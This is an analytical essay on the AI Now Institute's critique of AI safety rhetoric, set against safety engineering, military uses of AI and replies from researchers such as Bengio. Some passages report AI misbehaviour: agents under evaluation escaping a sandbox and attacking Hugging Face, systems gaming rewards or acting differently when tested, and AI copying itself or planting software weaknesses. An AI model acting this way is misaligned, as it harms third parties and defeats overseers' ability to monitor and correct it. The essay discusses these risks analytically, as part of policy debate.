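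A threshold also depends on how a society adds up harm. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, and societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many. On the individual scale, as Starr described it, each further day of one person's disability is worse than the day before, so one person disabled for a year counts as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. He observed that democracies mix the two scales, while autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal one in an effort to preserve themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West see US policy on AI moving in the same direction, because a government that puts national advantage first will find it easier to dismiss harm to particular soldiers and civilians.

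Khlaaf and Myers West simplify this history. Starr, who recommended the limit of 100 deaths per million, had a professional stake in nuclear power, so engineers with an interest in the technology helped to set the early thresholds too. Their stronger point is that regulators and elected representatives also took part. When Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, governments had not agreed on a comparable threshold for AI.

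### From a threshold to a failure rate

Engineers turn a threshold into requirements for particular equipment. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), applies to functions that must work on demand, such as shutting down a reactor. A risk assessment determines which level a function needs. The first three columns below give the levels as Khlaaf and Myers West list them, and the last gives the failure rate multiplied by 10,000.

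| Level | Works when needed | Chance of failure per use | Failures to expect in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | more than 99.99% | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |

Suppose an army uses a language model to translate 10,000 intercepted messages. It should expect one bad translation if the model is 99.99 per cent reliable, and 1,000 if it is 90 per cent reliable. A model that is 90 per cent reliable would impress most users, but it only just reaches the lowest level. The error counts are averages. Even at 99.99 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in the 10,000 is about 63 per cent, if failures are independent.

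The number of people hurt by a translation model's failures depends on how many there are, whether an analyst checks each translation, and whether the text goes into an archive or onto a list of targets. The same mistakes in translating restaurant menus would be a nuisance. Engineers therefore assess a system where people use it, along with the checks around it.

A benchmark score of 90 per cent does not even show that 1,000 of the 10,000 translations would be wrong, because the questions in a benchmark are rarely a fair sample of the job. Khlaaf and Myers West note that foundation models (large general-purpose models) do badly in languages other than English, especially Arabic, so a high score on mostly English tasks is a poor guide to Arabic phone calls. An engineer also wants to know how often the system makes the mistakes that lead to harm, but a benchmark usually counts all wrong answers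 alike, whether the system mistranslates a greeting or an address.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A perfect score on 1,000 questions shows only, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided the questions resemble the real work.

Some people would instead judge an AI system against the average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that standard because AI fails in unpredictable ways that differ from human error, and because safety concerns the harm a system does, regardless of who did the job before. This is convincing for a reactor's shutdown mechanism, which no person could replace, but less convincing for translation. If human translators made twice as many dangerous mistakes as the machine, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, and a threshold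 set without comparing the two would not reflect that.

### What "safety revisionism" means

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing traditional safety methods and terms with ill-defined substitutes. They apply it to the word "safety" itself. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and the international standard they cite defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". AI developers often use the word for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend, or for limiting the spread of dangerous abilities. Neither covers the ordinary hazards of a particular use, such as a model recommending the wrong dose of a drug by mistake.

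Their next example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulators in several industries base approvals on such documents. Google DeepMind's safety framework proposed using a safety case to set a target for a model's resistance to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards, because the threshold must first be set through public deliberation, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. Anthropic's policy referred to an "affirmative case" that its models would not cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object that no evidence could establish such claims, because they include no probability and no definition of a catastrophe.

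Red-teaming has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Researchers have repeatedly broken the adjusted safeguards. The closest engineering method is stress testing, where testers feed a system inputs at the edge of what it should handle and compare the results with a written requirement, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

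AI Now's main contrast is with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness rules. There is no test for vehicles in general. Engineers who assess a military system check whether it meets its specification (verification) and whether it does its intended job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk (validation). A set of puzzles and exam questions cannot establish either.

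The practical worry about a new field using old terms loosely is that a defence official responsible for managing risk will read "safety case" in a company's documents, assume that the system meets military standards and approve it. Khlaaf and Myers West describe this as something that can happen, but give no example of an official who made the mistake.

### The arms race and military AI

The US defence department already has a standard for system safety, which tells engineers to remove hazards where possible, reduce the rest, and judge the result against defined levels of acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of a race with China weakens this standard without anyone repealing it. If falling behind China would be a disaster, an unreliable system can seem acceptable by comparison. They argue that talk of existential risk has a similar effect, since it presents AI as so powerful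 that a country has to have it first. Without a public threshold, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Military and civilian standards also influence each other, so weaker standards in defence could later spread to policing or energy.

AI Now's best American example is Task Force Lima, which the defence department set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models. The task force chose general tests of capability over the department's traditional methods. It ended when the department created the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell. The cell's stated purpose was "rapid user-centric experimentation", and it disclosed little about its testing plans. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

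AI Now uses Gaza as its example of what can go wrong. Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic communications, and the results helped to identify targets. Another Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area from signals at nearby phone masts, but it did not account for children without phones or for phones that were switched off. A routine hazard analysis, in which engineers check what happens when each input is missing, would have found that flaw. Errors also build up when one system's output becomes the next one's input. Three steps that are each right 90 per cent of the time give a correct final answer only about 73 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody catches them.

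These cases show that armies have used poorly tested AI where mistakes kill, but they are weaker evidence of why. Khlaaf and Myers West do not show that fear of China or of human extinction influenced Israel's choices in Gaza. They also quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They argue that AI researchers had moved the word "safety" so far from its original meaning that Vance could mock it while calling for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety. But Vance was rejecting the warnings, and he might have done the same if they had come from reactor engineers. The paper makes a better case that rivalry with China lowers safety standards than that fear of extinction does.

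### What the summit critics asked of a new institute

Some of this reasoning had appeared in November 2023, in a joint statement by civil society participants at the Bletchley summit, which the AI Now Institute published. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first. They also set three priorities for any new national or international institute:

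- It should examine AI systems in the settings where people use them, as well as in the laboratory, and ask whether AI is the right tool for a task in the first place.
- It should be clearly independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to data and systems. Companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".
- It should not let the need for more research delay measures that governments already know how to take, such as compulsory transparency and testing.

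Asking whether to use AI at all is good engineering practice, because removing a hazard comes before reducing it. An institute that tests developers' finished models for dangerous abilities cannot easily ask that question. The British institute did not meet the second demand, because it depended on developers to give it access voluntarily.

The third demand does not fit easily with the 2025 paper, in which Khlaaf and Myers West concede that a society can take years or decades to agree on thresholds for a new technology. For critical and defence systems, they answer that thresholds already exist and AI must meet them like any other system. But many uses, such as hiring or tutoring, have no safety regulator. These would have to rely on the signatories' baseline of transparency and testing while society deliberated.

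### The British institute's new name

The British government turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and much of the criticism concerned what the institute had dropped. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected that bias and transparency were no longer among the institute's concerns. A government spokesperson replied that any government's first duty was to keep its citizens safe.

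AI Now's response, by Khlaaf, focused on the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and did not mention bias. She read the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier models in defence, where companies had recently announced a series of projects. She pointed out that the models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. Since such flaws "cannot be easily fixed or patched", she argued, the models needed the kind of evaluation that safety-critical systems receive.

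On this view, an institute that helped move these models into the armed forces could weaken the country's security in the name of protecting it. The statement warned about a partnership that had only just begun and made no finding about the institute's tests.

### Systems with no fixed use

The hardest objection is that classical methods assume a system with a known purpose. Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety specialists at the University of York, describes the usual practice in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers draw a system boundary that includes the parts the designers control. They then state the system's operating conditions and argue that it is safe under those conditions and in its intended use. They usually leave deliberate misuse aside.

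None of these steps is easy with a general-purpose model. Users may ask it for a poem, a legal opinion or malware, and no designer has a list of all the conditions it will meet. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), developers discover what such a model can do after training it, whereas traditional engineers define a system's abilities beforehand. The model's behaviour also changes with its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. Long concludes that an engineer who applies the usual methods to advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions of the kind studied in agent foundations.

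AI Now can use much of this to support its own case. If nobody can say what a model is for, nobody can say that it is safe, so a hospital or grid operator that wants to use it should have to specify the use and prove it safe. This answer is sound wherever an operator decides whether to use the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* supports it, concluding that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the system and setting around it.

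The argument does not cover harm that occurs when nobody has chosen a use for a system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had deployed the agents, so a rule requiring tests of each application before use would not have applied. This was a safety failure by AI Now's own definition, because a system harmed its surroundings. Yet Khlaaf and Myers West had dismissed worries about what models might do on their own as speculative, and said that measures of alignment were not about safety hazards. The incident shows that they were wrong to dismiss those worries, though it does not weaken their objection to vague claims.

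The incident also supported the engineers' argument, because OpenAI had relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it failed. David Robinson, who had led the drafting of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, wrote afterwards that AI laboratories should work like aviation or the nuclear industry, with several layers of safeguards so that one human error does not lead to disaster, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

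A safety case can get around the missing purpose by covering a deployment rather than a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for an AI agent that writes code at an example company, RobotCorp. The paper defines what lies inside the assured system, what belongs to its environment and what is out of scope. It also calls for a record of how the system may change while the safety claim still holds. The case can include the agent's permissions, the people who oversee it and monitoring for attacks on the company's other systems. However, the argument covers only RobotCorp. A developer with millions of customers would need either a great many cases or a general one, which would again lack a specific purpose.

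The quantified thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West want would also be hard to set, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often a model would cause one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work on frontier models, even though they are safety specialists at York and share much of AI Now's complaint. They also note that engineers multiply the probability of harm by its severity, so if extinction counts as infinitely severe, any chance of it, however small, makes the risk infinite and every such system unacceptable.

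British safety law requires operators to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and applying that rule depends more on judgment than on a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues also accept arguments without numbers, which safety engineers have long used. So even in safety engineering, the discipline AI Now draws on, a missing failure rate does not by itself make a safety argument worthless.

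### Have safety researchers met the objection?

Researchers worried about catastrophe were borrowing from safety engineering before AI Now's paper came out. In 2024 the British institute made safety cases a research programme, and its staff later published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of current systems show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. For more capable systems, they would have to show that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The paper also conceded that the methods were at an early stage.

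Feakins and colleagues examined this literature and found it far from established practice. Their main criticism is that the argument starts too late. A traditional safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas AI safety cases are mostly about whether tests found anything wrong with a finished model. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They also found a template that placed test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

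Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential proposal, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question whether the same fault in a model stops being a hazard when its effects fall just short of that threshold. This is close to AI Now's complaint about present harms, because even a flawless safety case for catastrophe can leave out harms such as a model misleading patients one at a time.

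Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful than AI Now about the remedy. They compare the safety levels that AI companies have defined for themselves with the integrity levels in the table above, and suggest that industry standards could make the two more alike. Companies' published tests and reports on new models already resemble the hazard logs that engineers keep. Feakins and colleagues see a beginning that needs people who know safety engineering, while Khlaaf and Myers West see a misuse of the field's vocabulary.

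Some evidence suggests that AI safety research is closer to engineering than its public image implies. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a review she did with Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. The company policies that AI Now criticises are not peer-reviewed research, so its criticism may be fair to those policies but not to the wider field. Kasirzadeh agrees with AI Now that the emphasis on extinction sidelines engineers who are repairing today's systems, and she too wants AI rules to borrow from aviation and medicine.

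The companies moved further in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep records that an agent cannot alter, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment.

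In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, its staff judge whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

This partly meets the engineers' objections. The work now starts during training, which answers part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues, and it covers the model together with the controls around it. It does much less to meet AI Now's political demand. OpenAI decides what "sufficient" means, and only an internal advisory group and a committee of its own foundation's board may check its decisions. The people who build the system still decide how much risk the public should accept, which was Starr's second question.

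The British institute has not taken over that question. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* acknowledged that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and offered to help industry agree on good practice. It said this practice might later inform formal standards, but that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements.

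Some of the sharpest doubts now come from people who fear catastrophe themselves. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid progress in AI, opposes a plan to make companies halt development whenever outside auditors find their safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and the likely result would be "safetywashing or regulatory capture". He adds that blocking dangerous releases may come too late, since a company's research can be stolen and misused before it releases anything.

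AI Now and Westover both fear official approval that means nothing, AI Now because it doubts the models' abilities and Westover because he expects those abilities to grow. Safety cases also fit poorly with the rest of AI Now's programme. They belong to a flexible style of regulation, in which a company chooses its own argument and a skilled regulator judges it, whereas AI Now generally prefers bans. A ban on using general-purpose models to select military targets, for example, would not require a safety case.

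## The safety researchers' answer

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe have often answered the charge that they draw attention away from present harms, but their main replies address critics in general rather than AI Now. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, responded to thirteen objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). Brauner and Chan (2023) defended the one-sentence extinction statement, which they had helped put together as volunteers, in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out what governments should do in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. *Science* published the final version, by 25 researchers, in May 2024.

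None of the three mentions AI Now by name, but all three answer a view that it holds. Myers West objected to the March 2023 open letter's call for a moratorium, saying that "it distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", in a news report that AI Now reposted as *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies to two named critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect advanced AI to spread slowly.

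### Preparing before there is proof

Several large companies intend to build artificial general intelligence. Bengio argues that nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend, and that the people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a reliable way to control even today's models. If people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, they might never regain it. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to establish, and nobody knows how much time remains. He concludes that governments should act now unless they have very strong evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

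Sceptics often ask why a machine would turn against its makers. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a well-meaning developer could produce a system with the wrong goals. Developers train a system by rewarding good behaviour, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to earn it without doing what they intended. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well throughout may go wrong in new ones.

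Bengio doubts that written rules would solve this. There is no problem if a system can easily reach its goal within the rules, but if they make the goal hard to reach, a capable system will probably find an interpretation that permits what it was going to do anyway, much as lawyers do for companies.

According to the Science paper, an AI system with bad goals might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to other computers or plant weaknesses in the software it writes. AI might also gain power without trying. If it works faster and more cheaply than staff, a company or an army that pays people to check its decisions will fall behind one that doesn't, so each may hand over a little more control to keep up.

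None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. As the York safety specialists pointed out, an infinite loss makes even the smallest probability decisive.

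Bengio replies that neither the probability nor the loss has to be extreme. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. The loss can be a finite eight billion lives, so a 5 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 400 million. A probability a hundred times smaller would still give an expected loss of four million.

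The calculation depends on the 5 per cent figure, which nobody can check against past catastrophes. Bengio accepts that such polls cannot settle policy alone and compares them to economists' long-range predictions. In his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he suggested averaging over a range of probabilities, such as those in a poll of experts. Averaging deals with disagreement among experts but doesn't correct a mistake they share.

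AI Now doubts that the companies are on course to build such systems at all, citing a further result from the March 2025 survey of AI researchers, in which 84 per cent thought the neural networks behind today's large models "insufficient to achieve AGI". Bengio's argument is compatible with that finding, because he thinks that some addition to current methods might be enough and that nobody can rule it out. His argument doesn't depend on AGI being close either. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has written a book on the control of AI, said in an interview for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence". In the same set of interviews, Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, said that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

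AI Now has a better answer, about the downsides of precaution. Bengio and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". That is plausible if preparation means research, trained inspectors and emergency powers that governments may never need, but much less so if, as AI Now expects, the companies help design the precautions and use them to secure their own position.

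An official who fears that China will build AGI first can also use the argument from a severe but uncertain disaster to justify going faster. Bengio calls the rivalry a "tragic dilemma" and worries that governments will dismiss loss of control as speculative while treating a rival's supremacy as real. He answers that an AI system outside human control would threaten both countries, so each has reason to invest in safety. This will persuade an official who already shares his estimate of the danger, but his opponents dispute that estimate.

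Bengio's argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats the absence of victims as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on preparation or which laws should wait while it prepares.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He replies that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that it would be odd to ask people to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. The comparison is fair for public debate but less reassuring for legislation, because the same few committees and specialists tend to handle every kind of AI law.

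Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms have the same roots. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. In their example, a health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, and because the system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The second root is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, let AI-generated risk profiles replace human judgment. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

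They propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm:

- democratic control over computing power and data, including government monitoring of very large uses of computing power;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, with a body to set standards and national agencies to enforce them;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI where the risk is very high, as in lethal autonomous weapons;
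- more money, much of it public, for work on safety, transparency and social effects.

Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think auditors could also catch a system that copied itself or resisted human control. The two writers concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

The health algorithm supports their argument well. Its designers chose a measurable proxy for what they wanted, and the system optimized for it, which is the fault that Bengio and colleagues fear in more powerful systems. But researchers could find the fault by comparing the algorithm's choices with patients' actual needs, and the designers could then choose a better measure. The worry is that nobody could make that comparison for an advanced system, because a capable system might behave differently when tested. A remedy for one problem may therefore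 be useless for the other, even though they share a cause.

AI Now's best reply concerns systems that work as their owners intend. Myers West and Kak wrote of unemployment systems "designed to embed austerity politics" and of surveillance "meant to erode autonomy" at work. Better technical control would make such systems more effective at doing harm. Brauner and Chan's second cause, weak accountability, covers these cases, as does their demand for a public say over what companies build, but the part of their argument that comes from safety research does not.

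The two sides also disagree about scope. Bengio and colleagues want the most pressing scrutiny to fall on "the few most powerful systems", trained on supercomputers that cost billions of dollars, and want to protect small, predictable models from bureaucracy. An algorithm that scores benefit claimants may be small and predictable, so the inspectorate they propose might never examine it. Other parts of their programme would address present harms. They want developers to be liable for foreseeable damage, and companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which includes work on bias.

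Critics allied with AI Now think the order in which society addresses AI's risks matters. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks why anyone should trust society to manage the risks of future AI if it will not do the hard work of managing the AI it already has. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, critics including a Google vice-president argue that attention to present concerns would also reduce the longer-term danger. They think flawed systems of modest ability, if connected to nuclear weapons for instance, are more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligence.

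This reverses Brauner and Chan's argument. If the remedies are shared, governments can start with harms they can already measure and be better prepared for whatever follows. Bengio would answer that this order is safe only if there is time to finish dealing with present harms first. His side's case for acting on present and future harms at once therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, which cannot be inferred from the claim that causes and remedies overlap.

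### Who profits from the warning

Some critics regard talk of extinction as a ploy by AI companies to promote their products or influence regulation. Safety researchers reply that a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. A firm that sells flood defences may exaggerate the risk of floods, but people still have to study the river to judge that risk.

Brauner and Chan add that the ploy theory overlooks the people who signed the statement. Most were academics who did not work for industry, and more than 100 were professors of AI. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

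The academics are only partly independent of industry. The Science paper lists university affiliations for nearly all its authors, but its acknowledgments disclose that one advised Google DeepMind, another joined that company after writing the paper, and others had founded or ran technology firms. Such ties are common in a field where companies pay for much of the research. They are a reason to read the arguments carefully, but not evidence that the arguments are wrong.

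Commercial interest can also encourage people to play down the danger. Bengio notes that many arguments for speeding up AI come from very rich individuals and technology lobbies that stand to profit in the short term. He compares the risk to pollution, because a company keeps the gains from a dangerous product while everyone bears the harm. He cites fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused horrible side effects, as cases in which companies put the public at risk for profit. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

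AI Now can accept all this, because its strongest complaint is about who gets to define the problem. At Bletchley, Kak said that people who represent the public should drive the discussion, and that private interests had "direct conflicts of interest in the outcome". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about news coverage in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable". The linguist Emily Bender, another critic of the industry, objected to how news coverage establishes who counts as an expert, and the magazine argued that interviewers are credulous with people from AI companies while ignoring critics or labelling them sceptics.

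This objection has force when outsiders cannot check a claim. If a company reports that its unreleased model is dangerous and nobody else can examine it, the public has only the company's word, and the company's interests are a reasonable ground for doubt. Those interests matter much less for arguments that anyone can inspect, such as the ones about rewards and competition. In a press article, *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) sensibly argue that AI executives may be self-serving when they call for a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger for that reason could still be catastrophic.

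### Binding law

The safety researchers' demands do not support the link AI Now sometimes implies between fear of extinction and a preference for voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues call for mandatory risk assessments "with enforceable consequences", legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and a register of the most advanced models. They would require companies to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development, since a test just before release may come too late. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed, so that governments could agree on the rules without first agreeing on how AI will develop.

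The programme is close to AI Now's in places, and differs most in which systems it covers and how it would restrict them.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues | AI Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove that a system is safe? | Developers of frontier models | Companies, at every stage of a system's life |
| Who checks? | Government experts and outside auditors | Independent testers, with access on terms set by regulators and researchers |
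| Which systems come first? | The few most powerful | Those already in use, together with new models |
| What are company promises worth? | They bridge the gap until regulation is complete | They are fragile until lawmakers write them into law |
| What may governments stop? | Development and use of exceptionally capable systems | Particular uses, such as emotion detection |

Given the overlap, Bengio argues that everyone who wants regulation "with effective teeth" should unite, because the technology lobby has already deflected or weakened laws in many countries and gains when its critics fight one another. He also shares some of AI Now's concern about power. He wants to prevent any single company or government from abusing the power of AGI, and suggests that governments could force AI companies to include civil society and independent scientists on their boards.

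Since then, politicians have taken up the demand. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

AI Now replies that a binding law can still suit the industry, as smaller firms feared licensing would in 2023. The Science paper is weak on this point. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI, and give this as a reason for developers to write safety cases, which could draw on the companies' knowledge of their own systems. That is very close to the arrangement AI Now and other groups complained about at Bletchley, in which companies "assign and mark their own homework". The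 paper gives governments the job of setting risk thresholds, hiring experts and penalising false claims, but a government that lacks expertise when it receives a safety case will struggle to do any of these things.

Some safety advocates would take frontier AI development out of private hands. *Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, proposed developing frontier AI in a secure international facility that keeps extinction risk below an acceptable level. This would remove the commercial race that AI Now condemns, but it would also concentrate enormous power in a single institution.

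### Whether warnings make good advertising

One reason to doubt that companies talk about extinction to sell AI is that such talk can hurt their business. A company that says its product could end humanity gives politicians a reason to restrict it, customers a reason to avoid it and lawyers something to quote after an accident. Ansari, for example, used the industry's warnings against it when she demanded a pause, asking how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted.

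The AI Now Institute argues that the warnings help the companies anyway. It compares them to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. It says people who hear that AI may soon be all-powerful become more inclined to use it and invest in it. AI Now quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which called it hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". To an investor, both claims suggest that the product will be powerful.

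Natasha Lennard, an allied critic, directs the charge at the executives themselves. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts the public from data centres and AI weapons while the executives grow rich.

The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, because AI companies have several audiences. A patient might avoid a dangerous chatbot, but a defence ministry may want a dangerous system before its rivals have one, and an investor may take the warnings as a forecast of enormous revenue. A company can also warn about a model that doesn't exist yet while assuring customers that the one on sale is safe. So the companies could profit from frightening the public, at least until governments act on the warnings.

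AI Now's version has the opposite defect, because almost any behaviour would fit it. Companies can be accused of hiding harm if they deny the danger and of advertising if they admit it. Figures on sales or investment would be a better test. We learn little from either argument about academics such as Bengio and Russell, who have no product to sell.

### The complaint that Bletchley left out extinction

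AI Now and many safety advocates were unhappy with the Bletchley summit for opposite reasons. AI Now signed the open letter against the summit's focus on remote dangers (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*, 2023). Control AI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, complained that the declaration did not mention extinction and that Sunak, who had spoken openly about it before, left it out of his closing remarks.

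PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, welcomed testing before release as a step in the right direction, but said that governments would eventually need rules that apply before a company starts training a model. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, had published a joint statement that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted compulsory registration of models above a certain level of ability, and red lines that would require any system that crossed them to be shut down immediately, but the governments at Bletchley agreed to neither measure.

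If people who fear extinction had captured the summit, the declaration would presumably have included the word "extinction", and governments would have agreed to at least one binding rule. The text is easier to explain as the work of diplomats who needed 28 countries to sign. It is also consistent with Kak's charge that industry captured the discussion, since a company that wanted to avoid obligations would have been content with a declaration that mentioned many dangers but imposed no requirements.

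### Attempts at agreement

In The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's four national academies, for medicine, engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences, called for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They also wanted the public to take part from the outset. They did not discuss what a government should do when the two concerns compete for money or parliamentary time. They wanted near-term risks tackled because these could erode trust and "hinder adoption of beneficial new technologies". That reason would not satisfy AI Now either, which often questions whether anybody should adopt the technology at all.

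The joint statement by civil society groups at Bletchley, published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, was a firmer agreement. AI Now signed it, and so did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks. The signatories asked governments to address "the full range of risks" and described action on present harms as "critical groundwork" for dangers that might come later. They said this should include laws requiring independent tests at every stage, legal liability, redress for injured people, and power for regulators to impose penalties. Both groups had therefore endorsed a text that allowed for future risks but put the enforcement of existing laws first.

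The signatories did not say how likely the later dangers were, nor did they propose a licence for frontier models or a power to halt their development. The two organisations agreed on a list of laws but judged the summit differently. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was pleased with its progress and wanted governments to build on it, while Kak complained of "complete industry capture".

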